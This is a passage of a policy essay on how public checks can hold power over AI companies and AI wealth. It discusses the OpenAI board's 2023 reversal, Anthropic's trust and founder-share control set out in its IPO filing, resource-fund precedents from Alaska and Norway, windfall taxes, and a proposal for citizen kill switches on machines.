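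Formal control may give a board little power in a crisis. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and the board gave in within five days. Three of the four directors who dismissed him lost their seats. The employees won because OpenAI could not have replaced them, but they may lose that advantage as AI does more of their work.

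### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, divides control between a trust and the company's seven co-founders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. The trust has seats for five trustees, who may not directly hold Anthropic stock. One of them is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

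A company that the co-founders own holds another special share, with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. New shares cannot dilute that vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, and could do so without losing it. If most of them cannot agree, the company casts the share's votes in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

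Since 2023, Anthropic has presented the trust as a way for people with no financial interest to weigh the public good against profit, because AI could affect many people who own no shares in the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says the company's governance structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but criticizes it for concentrating authority in a small group. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expects the company to spend billions more than it earns in its first years on the stock market, so pressure from investors is likely.

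Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who could make an AI company delay a product when the delay would cost it money. Sharma considers the trust's right to choose most directors a substantial power. But outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. In a company worth $1 trillion, that would mean buying roughly $100 billion of shares. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement.

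Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a safety officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must both approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. Sharma wants companies to say who can override a pause, and to work out in advance whether they could afford to pause for 90 days. The right to pause may be of little use to a company that can't afford to do so.

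The trust counts as a check because it can replace directors who behave badly. It does not share power with the public, who can neither choose nor remove the trustees. A public stake would not change this by itself. If Anthropic gave the government 5 percent of its ordinary voting shares, the public would have only about 2.5 percent of the vote, because those shares together can never carry more than 49.9 percent. The founders could still outvote everyone else. Anthropic has already put about 5 percent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, in shares that normally carry no votes.

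### Making a check hard to undo

Alaska's oil money has had two levels of legal protection. Since 1976 the constitution has protected the money saved in the state's fund, which the legislature cannot spend without an amendment that voters approve, and those savings are still there. Only ordinary law protected the yearly payment to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment to help close a budget gap, and the state supreme court ruled the next year that this was legal. A new governor won in 2018 after promising full payments, but the legislature has usually approved less.

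An amendment to the United States Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so constitutional protection is almost impossible to get at present. Giving more people the right to enforce an ordinary law would be easier. If any state or citizen could sue when a president emptied a public AI fund, the president would have to defeat many opponents in court, even if Congress was friendly. The OpenAI case suggests this can work, since two state officials changed the plans of one of the richest companies in the world.

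Property owned by many people may be harder to take away than a payment from the budget. Trammell and Ho take this to an extreme with "kill switches", devices that would let citizens shut down or even destroy machines they own. People without jobs could then stop production, as workers do in a strike. They use the idea mainly to illustrate real control, and admit that the risks could be immense. One angry owner, or a hacker, could do great damage. A switch that worked only when a million owners agreed would be safer and more like a strike, but a ruler with an automated army might still seize the machines.

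People also have to be willing to defend a check on power, and regular payments may not make them willing. Alaskans defend their dividend and Gulf citizens defend their benefits, but a ruler can satisfy both groups with money. Kuwait's council fell in 1938 partly because it had given so many people reason to oppose it. A body that decides on AI would probably last longer if people of all parties and regions had helped choose it and had seen it act on their complaints.

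Making rules permanent is risky because early rules are often wrong. Norway had to shrink Statoil and later lowered its spending limit from 4 to 3 percent. If it had written the state company's powers into the constitution in 1972, it might have been stuck with them. It makes more sense to permanently protect elections, courts and parliament's right to decide, and leave the size of the tax or dividend open to change.

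### Acting after the money starts

Democracies have often taxed private windfalls that were already under way. The United States taxed companies' excess profits at up to 95 percent during the Second World War. Britain put an extra 25 percent tax on oil and gas profits in 2022, a few months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed prices up, and later increased it. Norway took most of Statoil's income after the company had become powerful. These governments didn't need a fund or a special tax ready in advance because their legislatures could create one.

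These examples show that checks can work even if they start late, but they come from governments that still depended on their people. When the United States taxed war profits, it needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, who would not have accepted huge fortunes for arms manufacturers. Congress repealed the tax soon after the war ended.

Trammell and Ho leave the choice between cash, shares and funds to the public if and when the change to an AI economy begins, which assumes the public will still be able to choose. They do warn that the range of politically possible options may shrink. That could happen well before anyone automates an army. According to Roll Call, Sanders finds it hard to negotiate with AI executives because their companies can already spend money against their opponents in elections.
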